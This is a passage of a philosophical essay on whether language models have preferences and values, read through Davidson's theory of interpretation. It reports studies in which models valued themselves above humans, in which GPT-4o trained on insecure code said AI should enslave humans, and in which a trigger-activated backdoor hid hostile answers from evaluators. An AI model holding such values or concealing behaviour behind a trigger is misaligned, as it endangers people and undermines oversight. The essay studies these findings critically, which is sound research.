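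Larger models expressed their preferences more decisively, were more consistent when the researchers varied the presentation of a question, and made choices that fitted the utilities better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a circle like Maurice's. A model that chose at random between the outcomes in each pair would produce a circle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible results for three pairs are circular. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense. They also reported disturbing results, including that some models valued themselves above human beings.

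The models rarely chose in circles (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A). That is hard to dismiss as noise, but consistent choices aren't enough to show that a model wants anything. A program that always chose the longer description would never choose in a circle either. A more realistic worry is that the models had learned from human writing how people would rank the outcomes. A publisher might know which of 500 endings her readers would prefer, and answer every question about them consistently, without caring how any of the books ended.

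The order of the options can affect the answers too. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2024), Zheng, Zhou and colleagues tested 20 language models on factual questions and found that models tended to favour particular option letters, such as "A". Mazeika and colleagues ask each question in both orders, which cancels out this bias on average. But their method treats a model that always answers "A" as indifferent between the two outcomes, just like a model that answers at random. This is a reasonable way to avoid attributing a preference the model doesn't have, though it hides that the first model is responding to the letter and ignoring the outcomes.

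The apparent strength of a preference also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 51 per cent and "B" 49 per cent. At one setting it will choose "A" about half the time, and at the lowest it will choose "A" every time. Its preference would look much stronger at the lowest setting, although the model is the same. According to Millière and Buckner, Keeling and Street raised a similar problem for measuring how confident models are.

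Even if the answers reveal real preferences, the fitted utilities don't show that the models count anything as worthwhile. To show that, we would want to know a model's reasons for ranking some outcomes highly. A model might say that it prefers a new hospital to a new stadium because the hospital would save lives. We could check whether its choices follow that reason by asking it to choose between a hospital that would save no lives and a stadium that would save many.

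### Saying and choosing

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), Tagliabue and Dung compared what language models say they prefer with what the models do. They asked several versions of Claude about their preferences, then let the models move around a virtual environment and choose topics of conversation. They also attached costs and rewards to some options to see whether the models' choices would change.

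The models' stated preferences often matched their choices, though more closely for some models and conditions than for others. This match is better evidence of preferences than the answers alone, because a model could repeat human opinions about what is worth choosing without acting on them. The evidence is still limited, since the models also moved around the environment by producing text, and the same training could have shaped both their answers and their choices. Tagliabue and Dung also gave the models a questionnaire on topics such as autonomy and purpose in life. Rewording the instructions in ways that shouldn't have mattered changed the answers, and the two researchers remained uncertain whether they had measured the models' welfare.

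DeVita mentions 2026 work by Ren and colleagues in which models chose some kinds of images over others, and music over other sounds. A choice of high-frequency static over a photograph is useful evidence because the model is less likely to have copied it from people. It may also be harder to understand, because a model, like the man who counts blades of grass, could reliably choose something even though we can't see what there is to like about it.

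Goldstein and Levinstein think the instability of language models' behaviour may be the most serious threat to the view that the models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two replies. Each conversation may involve a different agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another, the next day, wants to write poetry. Or a model may have a single underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people to achieve it.

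The second reply is easy to abuse, because we could explain any inconsistency by saying that the model was trying to please somebody, just as we could make any choice rational by inventing a desire for it. The reply would be worth believing if it made a prediction, for instance that the model will change its answer when it learns what the user hopes to hear. If the answer also changes when we merely swap the order of the options, the desire to please doesn't explain much.

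### When narrow training changes other values

Davidson thought that attitudes come in large groups, so we might expect a change in one of a model's values to affect others. Betley, Tan and colleagues reported an example in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users code with security flaws without mentioning them. None of the examples was about ethics or politics. When they then asked the model selected open-ended questions unrelated to code, about 20 per cent of its answers were hostile or harmful. It said, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to these questions.

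Betley and colleagues then changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. The assistant wrote the same code, but the training no longer made its other answers hostile. The effect therefore seems to depend on the code's apparent purpose. An interpreter would make the same distinction, since a locksmith who teaches students to pick locks gives us no reason to suspect her of burglary.

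This fits Davidson's picture fairly well, but it's weak evidence for his theory. He held that attitudes are connected by reasons, as a woman's desire for bread is connected to her belief that a bakery sells it. There is no such connection between hiding a flaw in a program and wanting machines to enslave people. The two probably go together in the model because human writing contains many characters who are bad in several ways at once. Researchers at OpenAI found support for this explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They linked a pattern of internal activity to a "toxic persona" and could increase or reduce the hostile answers by strengthening or weakening that pattern.

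The effects of training can also spread in more welcome ways. When Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, its political bias decreased even in situations the training hadn't covered. Results like these show how changes spread through existing models, but Davidson's claim was about what any creature must be like to have attitudes at all. He could have accepted the results whether or not the changes spread. If training on insecure code had changed nothing else, he could have said that the model had learned a habit and acquired no new value.

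### Whose preference it is

A language model cannot keep a pet, so when it says that it would like a parrot, it isn't clear whose preference it is expressing. It may be answering for an imagined person, for the helpful assistant that its developers trained it to resemble, or for the user.

In the simulated town of Smallville, a single language model wrote the plans of both the resident who organised a Valentine's Day party and the residents she invited. If one guest would rather have stayed at home, that preference and the organiser's wish to go would belong to different characters, so the model wouldn't have contradictory desires. We can attribute the preferences separately because each character has its own memories and goals, which explain what it does.

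Betley and colleagues found something similar within one assistant. They trained a model to write insecure code only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, and it then gave hostile answers to other questions only when the trigger was present. Anyone who measured its preferences without knowing about the trigger would have described an ordinary assistant. Asking which values the model really has may be like asking whether an actor who plays Othello one night and Iago the next is really jealous or envious.

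The comparison with an actor is only partly helpful, because an actor has desires of his own outside the role. A language model may have no desires apart from those of the characters it produces, and its playing a character doesn't show that it has any. To test this, we could give the model the same choices while it plays a pirate, a banker and a nurse. A preference that appeared in all three, even when it didn't suit the character, would be a better candidate for a preference of the model itself. But it might also be a habit that training had left in all its characters.

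Interpretationists attribute a desire to whatever has the behaviour that the desire explains. On this view, the desire for the party belongs to the resident of Smallville, if it belongs to anyone, and the aim of winning at chess belongs to the assistant in that one conversation. This is a reasonable way to keep track of preferences, but it means results about "what GPT-4o values" may be about only one character under one set of instructions.

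### The five claims applied to models

The measurements fit the coherence claim. Researchers became more willing to attribute preferences to models as the models' choices became more consistent, and they doubt those attributions when rewording a question reverses the answer. Coherence may be necessary for having preferences, but it isn't sufficient, because a model that perfectly predicted an imaginary person's answers would also be coherent.

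The evidence provides very little support for or against the claim that desire requires a sense of worth. Models readily explain why the outcomes they choose are good, but their training data contains millions of such explanations. The theories under which models most easily count as having desires don't require a sense of worth. If the simulated resident of Smallville wanted to hold a party, it's hard to see why that would have depended on the program recording conclusions about her values.

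Language models are a poor test of the claim that an agent must share some of our values to have desires. They learned from our writing, and developers then rewarded them for answers that people liked, so we would expect their expressed values to resemble ours even if the claim were false. A better test would be a system that had learned to act and communicate without human text, and whose aims we could work out only by watching it.

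The disturbing preferences that Mazeika and colleagues found don't refute the correctness claim. A model that really values its own existence above human well-being is surely wrong about that, but the claim is only about most of an agent's basic values, and the model could still be right about health, friendship and honesty. The hostile version of GPT-4o doesn't refute the moral claim either. Most of its answers weren't hostile, so if it had values, some of them may still have been moral. But the hostile answers were easy to understand, and a model that gave only hostile answers would be no harder to interpret than the tyrant.
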